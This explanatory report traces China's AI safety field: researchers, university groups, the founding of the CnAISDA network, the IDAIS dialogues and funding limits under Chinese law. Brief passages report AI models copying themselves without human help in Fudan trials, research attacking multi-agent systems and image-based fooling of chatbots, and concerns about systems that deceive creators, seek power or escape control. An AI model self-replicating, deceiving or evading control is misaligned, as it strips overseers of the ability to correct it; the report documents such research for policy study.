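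Zeng was prominent in AI ethics before Concordia existed. He led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, which BAAI published in 2019 and which are probably the ones Tse helped with. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper on cooperation between cultures in AI ethics with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn helped to found. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. His tie to the community is also weak. He has worked with its members and agreed with them in public, but his position comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the city of Beijing.

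### The university groups

The professors who lead university safety research mostly built their reputations in ordinary machine learning. Eight of the 11 key groups in Concordia's 2024 report had a senior safety author who had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference or ranked among the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. Researchers with such records did not need a fellowship from effective altruists to start their careers. Some of their students may have taken the community's online courses, but there is no public count.

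Peking University has the best-documented contact with the community. Tse and Ng co-wrote *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) with Ji Jiaming and colleagues there. Yang Yaodong, another co-author, studies how a smaller model can learn to correct a larger one's answers. If that works, it might help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, one of the hardest parts of the alignment problem. Researchers at a second Peking laboratory found that they could read a language model's representation of someone's beliefs from the activity of its artificial neurons. The university's tie to the community counts as weak because it rests on shared authorship with Concordia and the university pays its own professors.

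At Tsinghua University, one group worked with the company RealAI to show that altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The group also built a team of chatbots that attacks systems made up of several AI agents. Huang Minlie leads another Tsinghua group, which studies conversational AI. This research has no documented tie to the community.

Tsinghua's College of AI launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, at an event Labenz attended. Speakers repeatedly said they hoped the hub would become like Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two shared workplaces in the community where safety researchers from different organisations meet. The research presented there credited earlier work by the Western safety organisations METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Palisade Research, and by Britain's AI Security Institute. The hub's founding board includes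 a European professor who is moving to Beijing.

This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the founders said whom they were copying. The influence also went beyond exposure and reached the third level, an institution, though it is too early to know if this one will last. The tie is weak for now, since there is no sign that the community pays for the hub or supplies its staff. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the launch.

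Fudan University in Shanghai has no documented tie to the community, although its researchers work on several of the questions the community focuses on. Its language-processing group has studied how to make models forget dangerous knowledge, how to watermark their output, and what goes wrong when they use outside tools. In December 2024 another Fudan team reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could copy themselves without human help in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The team wrote that it had followed the methods OpenAI and Google used to test their own models. If the community had any influence here, it came through the safety policies of large American companies. A Fudan governance centre has also summarised the 2026 international safety report for its readers, in Liu and Yuan (2026), *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, but this shows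 only that the centre was exposed to the report.

Labenz draws a bolder conclusion from the similarity between Chinese and Western papers. He called *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from China, "a total LessWrong cultural victory", because it starts from the gap between a model that behaves well and one whose internal workings reflect human values. Writers on LessWrong worried about that gap early, but by 2026 it was a standard topic in machine learning, and a student could learn about it without visiting the site.

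One of Labenz's own examples suggests the opposite. At an event near the World AI Conference, he saw a Chinese team present a way to confine a model's dangerous knowledge to parts that developers can remove. Anthropic and the American company AE Studio published a very similar idea the same month, and Labenz thinks the two teams reached it separately.

The community's social habits have spread less well. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety whether colleagues discussed over lunch how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and whether they read *AI 2027*. The professor said no to both, called *AI 2027* "too political", and then asked whether Americans do that.

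### Few places to work

A Chinese graduate who worries about AI risk has few ways to make a living from it. Nick Corvino, who used to live in Beijing, wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that he had met many talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. But such graduates are still expected to get a "real" job eventually, and he found no established career path outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of posts. He wrote that in China AI safety is "more of a hobby", whereas in San Francisco, Washington or London it can lead to a very well-paid career.

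Corvino thinks the main obstacle is money, whereas Lao Mein earlier put more blame on effective altruism's image. The two explanations are compatible, since Lao Mein also wanted the field to pay its researchers well.

The state-backed bodies have few openings. Zhou Bowen chairs the AI safety standards group at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Corvino calls the group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country, but its few positions go to people who are already established. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, added few jobs because it began as a network of people who already had posts at Tsinghua, BAAI and elsewhere.

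China also has a commercial market for AI safety work. A company that wants to launch a public AI product there must get on a government register, which now lists more than 6,000 companies. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the firms that help companies register. Some of these firms also test models for safety. Their work follows what regulators require and customers will pay for, which may have little to do with loss of control.

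Corvino worries most that researchers in China will struggle to do safety work that nobody has asked for. When he became interested in AI safety in 2019, many ideas that are now almost mainstream sounded like science fiction. Small Western non-profits could pursue them for years without persuading a government or a company that they mattered. A Chinese researcher usually has to work inside an institution, where seniority and credentials count for more. Labenz came to the same view after his trip. He thinks Chinese universities took up AI safety faster than American ones, but that China has no equivalent of the non-profit sector in which the Western field began.

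Nobody has published a sound count of the people working full-time on AI safety in China, so a comparison with Western estimates would mean little. Lao Mein's figure of 10 to 20 in 2023 was a guess, and it came before most of the growth in research. Concordia's data does not provide a count either, as EconoTimes points out, because it measures papers, not jobs. One professor with three safety papers in a year is enough for a "key group", even if she spends most of her time on other work, while a full-time policy analyst who never publishes a technical paper does not appear in the data.

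The founders of the Tsinghua hub want to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. If they succeed, some of the next generation of Chinese safety researchers may train at the community's own institutions, as Tse did.

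## How did China come to have its own AI safety institute?

On 11 February 2025, at a side event of an international AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese scientists and former officials launched China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight existing institutions and does not test AI models. Its leading figures had already signed joint warnings with Western scientists about extreme risks from AI. The safety community had organised or helped to pay for several of those warnings, so it can claim some of the credit for CnAISDA's creation, as can the British government, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese scientists themselves.

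### Signing statements

In May 2023, several Chinese academics and industry leaders, including Zeng Yi, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) counts the statement among the international events that made AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though economic growth still came first.

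The statement was easy to sign because it didn't commit anyone to a policy. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing laboratory BAAI went further that year and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group that Max Tegmark runs and Jaan Tallinn helped to found. Huang has not withdrawn his support, but by 2025 he was arguing that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. BAAI has also produced little safety research, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, so even a signature on a demanding letter is a poor guide to what the signatory's institution will do.

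The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought Chinese and Western scientists together in person. Two Western and two Chinese scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. All four built their reputations outside the community. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, and much of its money came from the community. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants to the forum worth $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation, an American charity outside the community, gave another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The forum takes no money from AI companies.

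The scientists have met five times, and they published a joint statement each time.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators without human help, or that enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
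| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on ways to verify them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Chinese participation grew quickly. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists four signatories based in China for the Oxford statement, 13 for Beijing and 12 for Venice. The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Toby Ord also signed the Beijing statement. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say that the officials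 in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but they do not name them, and they have a strong interest in reporting that the meetings went well because their organisation exists to hold them.

The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), matters most to the history of CnAISDA. Its signatories included Yao, Zeng and two others who would become closely linked to CnAISDA. According to its summary, they urged states to encourage AI safety institutes, and China had one five months later.

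### The British invitation

The British government could invite the Chinese state, which no charity could do. In November 2023 it held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and asked China to come, despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, and China signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Beijing was already looking for a role in AI safety and had published its own plan for global AI governance a few weeks earlier.

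Britain and the United States used the Bletchley summit to announce the first two AI safety institutes, which gave Chinese experts a government body to copy. The countries there also commissioned the scientific report that Bengio chairs. Zeng joined its expert panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin became a senior adviser. Bengio had his own standing among Chinese scientists, but governments had given him this task.

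Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among the countries that agreed there to build a network of AI safety institutes. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, it had ten members, including Kenya and Singapore. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists explanations that observers gave in private for China's absence. Chinese bureaucrats may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The lack of a Chinese institute was probably at least part of the reason.

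### Rival candidates

Singer and colleagues found no sign that China might create an institute until BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, when Tegmark raised the subject during a panel on AI safety and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. In a July document, the Communist Party promised a system for supervising AI *anquan*. Some people took this as a sign of support from China's leaders, although the document did not mention an institute.

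Several groups then tried to claim the role. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Beijing and Shanghai each opened a municipal body, and Zeng led the one in Beijing. People also set up websites claiming to represent the national institute. In late October and early November, AI policy experts in Beijing still said that China had not announced a national institute.

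Foreign institutes that wanted a Chinese partner therefore had to choose one themselves. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) reviewed the options and picked out five: BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a policy institute at Tsinghua, the standards committee TC260, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT was already testing models on a platform called Fangsheng. Most of its tests covered matters such as violent content, gender bias and "public order and morality", but some checked whether a model demanded rights for itself or showed hostility to people. A CAICT report on the platform prominently cited Geoffrey Hinton's worry that AI might take over. Any Western influence on those tests probably came from Hinton, who does not belong to the community.

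CnAISDA included four of the five, with Tsinghua as a whole replacing its policy institute, and left out TC260. The other members are Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and an industrial research centre under the same ministry as CAICT. The two municipal bodies are not members, although Zeng is one of CnAISDA's named experts. Singer and colleagues think a network suited the government because it avoided choosing one institution over the others.

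### What CnAISDA is and who speaks for it

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes and governments. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. At launch, its website was only in English and described the network as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad. CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year.

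The largest difference from the British institute is that CnAISDA does not test models. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI all run safety tests, but they did so before they joined. CnAISDA gives no developer a reason to submit a model for testing, and it has no known power to demand one. Its position in the state is also vague. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

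CnAISDA does have well-connected people. Andrew Yao (姚期智) is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He had been making the same case in joint statements with foreigners, and because he also made it in China, those statements are hard to dismiss as a performance for the West.

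Xue Lan (薛澜) directs the Tsinghua policy institute and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. ChinaTalk calls him "China's ultimate tech-policy guru". He and Yao co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio and others that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". In 2021, a government advisory committee that Xue chaired had already published ethical norms for AI, including one that AI should always stay under human control.

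Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her at first. She led work as early as 2019 on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. She also signed the Beijing and Venice statements. But when she announced CnAISDA in the *South China Morning Post*, she disagreed with Bengio, who has warned that releasing the parameters of ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open models might be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Many of the world's leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so her view also suited China's national interest.

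Zeng Yi (曾毅) has perhaps been the most direct of the four in diplomatic settings. In 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council on AI and warned that advanced systems might cause human extinction.

### Did the idea spread from abroad?

Singer and colleagues interpret these events as ideas spreading from one political system to another, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. In their account, international statements and summits raised the standing of the few Chinese scientists who already worried about catastrophic risk. These scientists adapted the model of the British and American institutes to Chinese politics, and the government accepted the result because it served China's interests. They conclude that ideas about AI safety can cross borders without a treaty, provided they don't conflict with a country's existing goals.

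The document that CnAISDA's founders presented in Paris supports the part of this argument about ideas. In it, they called for scientific agreement on "red lines", the central demand of the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, and for "early warning thresholds", a topic on the agenda in Venice. They also warned of AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Yao and Xue signed both IDAIS statements, were on the programme for the Paris launch, and lead the institutes that hosted it. The shared language could have come from elsewhere, but together with the overlap in people, it is good evidence that the dialogues influenced CnAISDA.

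The Chinese version is slightly weaker, since it promises early warnings about such systems and does not mention thresholds, but it contains a direct equivalent of "existential risk", 生存性风险. In 2018 Benjamin Todd worried that the phrase would sound like the title of a video game, but by 2025 a government-backed Chinese network was using a version of it in a diplomatic document.

Some ideas also spread from China to other countries. Xue led the drafting of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, one that benefits every country but that no country will supply adequately alone. Two months later, the Venice signatories made the same phrase the theme of their statement. By then Xue and his colleagues were helping to write the international position, so it is misleading to describe their role as the diffusion of Western ideas into China.

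Singer and colleagues have more difficulty explaining why CnAISDA did not copy the British institute's distinctive contribution, which was to have a government body test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. They themselves say that the Chinese government probably supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

That concession is close to DigiChina's competing explanation, that China wanted a say in international AI governance. The Chinese government had said in 2017 that it intended to participate actively in governing AI globally, and by late 2024 other countries' institutes were meeting without China. The institute's English-only website would make sense for a body with a foreign audience, as would its name, which puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

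Diplomatic ambition is probably why the government allowed CnAISDA to exist, but it doesn't fully explain why the institute talks about catastrophic risk. By early 2025 other institutes were paying less attention to the subject. France and India had announced theirs in January without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have done the same and still joined the other institutes. Its representatives instead returned to the dangers that had motivated the first institutes, most likely because Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng believed those dangers were real.

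### Were Chinese scientists worried already?

The concern itself may owe little to anyone abroad. Huang Tiejun wrote in 2015 that a machine "superbrain" could match or surpass the human brain and go on improving itself. He was hopeful about this, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research in 1978, came to the problem through the unreliability of neural networks. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. The community's argument, by contrast, depends on highly capable systems. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

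These examples, along with Fu's 2019 principles and the norms from Xue's committee, show that influential people in China were discussing control of AI well before the 2023 statement on extinction. They do not show that the discussion was completely independent of Western work. Huang's essay appeared a year after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and his 2021 paper with Gao Wen drew on that book. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that the 2021 paper lists roughly the same problems as earlier Western lists and adds some confused reasoning of its own.

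Early concern also does not explain the timing. It had led to essays, research papers and ethical norms, but nobody seems to have proposed a national safety institute until Britain and the United States had created theirs. The scientists got the idea of an institute from abroad, even if they had become concerned largely on their own.

### How much credit belongs to the community?

The community's most direct contribution was the 2023 statement on extinction, because one of its own organisations wrote it and collected the signatures. Its money also helped to sustain the dialogues. Without a grant from Open Philanthropy, Yao and Bengio could still have met, since they are famous scientists who attend many conferences, but five meetings with agreed texts in two languages would have been harder to arrange. The terms that reappeared in Paris came from those texts. Tegmark's remarks at the BAAI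 conference were a smaller contribution. His institute is tied to the community through Tallinn, but the idea to which the Chinese panellists responded eagerly was already well known.

The British government invited China to the Bletchley summit, and the British and American governments created the institutes that China's experts wanted to match. The summit's focus on frontier AI suited the community, and to the extent that its members had persuaded British officials, they were indirectly responsible for part of Britain's influence. The Chinese government itself decided to back CnAISDA.

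The community had more effect on what CnAISDA's leaders say in its name than on whether CnAISDA exists. China would probably have set up some kind of institute without the community, since ten jurisdictions had one by the time of the Paris summit and China would not have wanted to be the only major AI power without one. But that institute might well have resembled the French or Indian one, with less to say about existential risk and fewer terms in common with foreigners for discussing it.

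### Since the launch

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels with foreign experts. The speakers discussed subjects that were probably new to many in the audience, such as technical ways to verify what other countries' developers are doing. An AI Frontiers article by the same three authors as the Carnegie paper called the panels notable but "only words". CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own, and it had done little to reduce large-scale risks.

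A year later the Chinese government launched a much grander organisation at the same conference. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This is further evidence that Beijing cares a great deal about its place in global AI governance. It also makes CnAISDA less important as a way of securing that place, since China now hosts an international organisation of its own.

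The scientists' contacts with the West have continued, mostly through the older dialogues. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Heide took a Safe AI Forum delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026 for a joint safety seminar. Wired's *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too* (2026), by a reporter who attended BAAI's conference that June, describes sessions there on recursive self-improvement, the idea that models could rewrite their own code and keep getting better. Two years earlier, the news from the same conference had been that Chinese experts liked the idea of a safety institute. Recursive self-improvement is one of the community's oldest fears, but it is also a research goal, so interest in it need not mean alarm.

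The most recent IDAIS statement, from London in April 2026, is more urgent and more practical than the earlier ones. Its signatories warned that within a year people with very few resources could mount some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. They mentioned loss of control mainly as a future danger. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They also wanted a legal agreement to back these rules, because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

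The signatories considered delays especially important for open-weight models. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed, although such a rule would heavily affect Chinese developers. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, then published the full text in Chinese and English as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories also asked the leading AI countries, particularly China and the United States, to build their own capacity to test whether frontier systems can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain's institute had set out to do this kind of work in 2023, but CnAISDA's founders had left it out.

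## Who pays for AI safety work in China?

Most of the money for AI safety work in China comes from the state, through universities and government-backed laboratories. Companies also buy safety testing, mainly to satisfy regulators. Grants from the safety community built much of the field in the United States and Britain but seem to play a small part in China. The community helped pay for the scientists' dialogues that influenced CnAISDA, but the Safe AI Forum, which runs them, is an American charity, and a research group in Beijing would find it much harder to accept the same money.

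Coefficient Giving and similar funders usually find a few people with a promising idea, pay them to pursue it and renew the grant if the results are good. This approach requires that people can easily start a non-profit, take foreign money and choose their own subject, and Chinese law makes all three difficult.

### Two laws from 2016

Charity in China grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and scandals followed. In the best-known case, in 2011, a young woman named Guo Meimei showed off her wealth online while claiming a connection to the Red Cross. The 2016 Charity Law, partly a response to these problems, gave charities a clearer legal status and tax incentives, and in return required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision.

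Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk that the government wanted private money to help deliver services it had already approved, such as education and health care, and did not want charities to set their own agenda. Article 4 of the law now puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership. Corvino attributes this wording to the 2016 law, but according to EconoTimes, a 2023 amendment added it.

The Charity Law encourages donors to choose causes that the government already considers useful, but nothing in this account suggests that it forbids a Chinese billionaire to pay for research on loss of control over AI.

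The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, may matter more for AI safety. It puts foreign non-profits under the supervision of the public security authorities, which run the police. A foreign non-profit can work in China, or pay anyone there to work on its behalf, only if it registers an office there or carries out temporary activities through a Chinese partner.

### Following $1 million to Beijing

Suppose an American foundation wants to give $1 million to an independent group in Beijing that tests AI models for signs of deception.

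American tax law allows the grant if the foundation either establishes that the group is equivalent to an American public charity or supervises the spending and reports on it to the tax authorities. The foundation must also make sure that the payment does not break American sanctions.

If the foundation bought a stake in the group instead, a separate rule might apply. In August 2023 President Biden signed an order that banned some American investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to notify the government of others. The order took effect in January 2025, according to Leia Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

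The foundation then has to choose a legal way to make the grant in China. Registering an office makes little sense for a single grant, so it looks for a Chinese partner. By law, the partner must be a government body, a public institution such as a university, or a registered non-profit. Companies don't qualify, so if the Beijing group is a company, it has to persuade an eligible organization to take part.

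The partner files the project with the authorities. The foundation pays the $1 million into the partner's bank account, and the partner keeps separate financial records for it. The group can start spending the money on the project only after that.

Any of these steps might go smoothly, but the partner has good reason to refuse, because it would take on extra paperwork and police attention for somebody else's research. Even if it agrees, the group has money only for a temporary project and no assurance that it can pay its staff afterwards.

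A university laboratory would find it easier to receive a grant, because the university could act as the partner. But the grant would then support researchers who already have an employer, and would do little to create the kind of small independent organisation that the community's funders have backed in the West.

### The figures behind the shortage

ChinaTalk reports that Shawn Shieh, a research associate at the British think tank ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home after the Overseas NGO Law. Growth in Chinese giving could also explain part of the change, because it would reduce the foreign share even if foreign grants stayed the same.

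Chinese donors still give far less than American donors. Corvino puts charitable donations in 2023 at about $21 billion in China and $557 billion in the United States. The Chinese figure matches the 151 billion yuan in *Giving China 2024*, a report by a Tsinghua University institute and Yishan Data that EconoTimes cites. The US figure matches the estimate in *Giving USA*, an annual report on philanthropy.

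The Chinese total counts money and goods received by social organisations and the Red Cross, so it may leave out gifts made directly to a public university, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 to one. The difference in billionaires' wealth doesn't explain it either, since American billionaires together are only about four times as rich as Chinese ones, according to Forbes.

The source of donations matters as much as the total. In China, companies supplied 77% of giving in 2023 and individuals 22%, whereas in the United States individuals supplied 67% and companies 7%. AI safety in the West got much of its early money from a few very rich people, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who could back an idea that most people considered strange. A Chinese company has to consider its regulators and its reputation, so it is more likely to fund a school than AI safety work.

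Health and education received 62% of Chinese donations that year. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion), but EconoTimes points out that nobody knows how much of this, if any, went to AI safety. One per cent would be about $20 million, enough to transform a field with so few independent jobs.

Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety. The lower end looks too low even for 2025, when Coefficient Giving alone committed more than $250 million. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* had forecast more than $500 million for that year, but that figure included biosecurity. The upper end is probably out of date for 2026, since Coefficient Giving committed more than $300 million in August alone.

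### Grants for work with China

The clearest examples of grants for dialogue with China are those to the Safe AI Forum.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 in two grants | Before its change of name in November 2025 | Work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |

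The grants total about $1.6 million, more than a quarter of it from Packard. Open Philanthropy's share equals about a third of one per cent of what it committed to AI safety in 2025 under its new name.

Funding for research about China is harder to measure. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $2.5 million for general support, and GovAI's affiliates or associates include Brian Tse and Leia Wang. Some of the grant may have helped people who study China, but a general grant does not have to be divided by subject. ChinaTalk also sought $150,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund for a project on US–China relations and AI safety, in a proposal titled *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*. The project was meant for English-speaking readers, so the money would have paid for coverage of China, not safety research there.

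Public records are a poor guide to how much funding reaches China itself. Open Philanthropy uses its own principles to decide which grants to include in its database, so the absence of a Chinese recipient would not prove that it never paid one. A Chinese group might also prefer not to advertise support from an American foundation. EconoTimes notes that the available donation figures do not show how much money independent Chinese groups receive from any source.

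### Coefficient Giving looks for a China specialist

In 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for a China specialist to increase its spending on this work. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job notice for its global catastrophic risks teams, described a role supporting Chinese contributions to AI safety and "useful cooperation between China and the West", for example through the IDAIS meetings. Applicants had to speak fluent Mandarin and have a strong background in Chinese politics, business or a related field.

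The job was one of more than ten that Coefficient Giving was trying to fill that spring. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* advertised the vacancies in May and said Coefficient Giving was set to fund more work on the United States, China and AI.

Coefficient Giving had enough money but too few grantmakers. Each was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. One of them wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that hiring one fewer person usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. The organisation had extended the deadline for the whole hiring round by a week because too few people had applied.

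The China post was especially hard to fill. The grantmaker said some generalist jobs suited new graduates, but the China expert needed several years of experience. Probably few people who know Chinese politics that well also know the safety community and want to work for one of its funders.

If the specialist gave away even $10 million in a year, that would be more than eight times the two Open Philanthropy grants to the Safe AI Forum combined. The job notice does not say the money would go to organisations inside China. Dialogues and research elsewhere would fit its description just as well and be much easier to fund.

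### What the state pays for

Inside China, the largest organisations doing safety work belong to the government or depend on its support. Corvino points out that safety is not the main purpose of any of them, so their safety researchers compete for resources with colleagues who have other goals.

Over about eighteen months, the Chinese government launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, according to Wang. One per cent of 100 billion yuan would be about $140 million, more than many Western safety organisations could spend. Foreign investors became less important to Chinese start-ups over roughly the same period in which Chinese non-profits turned to domestic funding. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. People seeking money for AI or charitable work increasingly have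 to find it in China, often from the state.

State money can fund excellent research, but it usually comes with a job in an established institution, so it does little to support the independent work that Corvino wants.

### Selling safety

Companies also pay for safety work, because they need it to comply with Chinese regulation. Before launching a chatbot to the public, a developer has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China that the chatbot will not give politically unacceptable answers. The developer submits a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, divided into 31 categories of risk.

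Corvino reported in ChinaTalk that he posed as a representative of a student start-up and contacted sellers on the shopping site Taobao, the cheapest end of this market. They quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000–$11,000) to prepare a full registration, and one offered a refund if the regulator refused the application. Successful applicants may also qualify for local subsidies, in some cases worth millions of yuan, so the state indirectly helps pay for some of this paperwork.

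Other companies do more technical work. RealAI, whose chief scientist is Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, tests models against attacks, monitors them after launch, and publishes safety research. Its services also cover loss of control. NetEase, better known for its video games, provides tests for dangerous capabilities. The model developer Zhipu AI has said it used these tests before release, so at least one company has bought something closer to what the community means by safety.

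It is hard to tell how large that demand is. RealAI would not tell Corvino how many customers it had. BotSmart, which tests models for "ideological alignment", claimed that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024. That would be more than half of all the donations Chinese charities received the year before. BotSmart also predicted that the market would grow to 242 billion yuan by 2028, at an average of 22.3% a year, but its totals work out to about 28%. Corvino did not believe the forecast. He noted that developers who build on an already registered open model have less checking to do, and that regulators have shown much more interest in political content than in biological weapons or loss of control.

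AI agents could change that. An agent that makes payments or operates other software can cause damage without producing a forbidden sentence, so a list of blocked words is a poor defence. Corvino expects regulators to hold companies responsible when agents misbehave. If the penalties are severe enough, developers may start paying for tests that could find such problems in advance.

Consulting involves a similar trade-off. A group like Concordia AI could charge developers for safety advice, but clients pay for help with problems they already recognise.

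### Is money the main obstacle?

Corvino thinks a lack of money holds back AI safety work in China more than a lack of concern does. He rejects both the view that Chinese people care little about AI risk and the view that a speech by Xi Jinping means the problem is being dealt with. Zhu Xiaohu's self-funded group has made slow progress, which fits Corvino's explanation.

ChinaTalk has some financial interest in the question, since it has asked donors to support its own work on the subject. Its case is still convincing about independent careers, but weaker about the field as a whole. Chinese researchers' output of frontier safety papers has grown severalfold since 2023 with hardly any independent philanthropy. Universities and state laboratories evidently had enough money for that, although a count of papers cannot show which questions their researchers had to leave alone.

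Sending money from abroad is the obvious remedy, but it carries a serious risk. Some people sympathetic to the community fear that if an American foundation gave millions of dollars to Chinese safety groups, the Chinese government would see it as a foreign attempt to slow down one of the country's most important industries. It might then turn against the groups, and even against the idea of AI safety. Chinese scientists who had never taken foreign money would suffer too, because their concerns would seem to come from America. This would be a larger version of the blacklisting that 80,000 Hours feared in 2018.

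No known case shows what would happen if a foreign foundation tried this with AI safety. The fear is reasonable because the Overseas NGO Law already assigns the police to watch foreign non-profits. The Safe AI Forum's meetings in Beijing and Shanghai are some evidence against it, since American donors support the forum. But these were small meetings led by scientists whom the government already respected, so they are weak evidence of how it would react to a network of new organisations with foreign budgets.

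Corvino does not recommend sending large sums. He thinks Beijing would be unlikely to allow it even if officials fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk. So he disagrees less than it appears with the people who fear a crackdown. Independent Chinese researchers may lack money more than anything else, but the safety community cannot simply supply it, because the shortage results partly from political decisions about who may fund whom.

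A Chinese donor would have a better chance. Corvino estimates that one or two committed billionaires could finance a sizeable field, and they would not need a foreign partner or the approval that goes with one. They would still have to comply with the Charity Law, and would probably find it easiest to fund a university laboratory, which would bring in more researchers without giving them much more independence.

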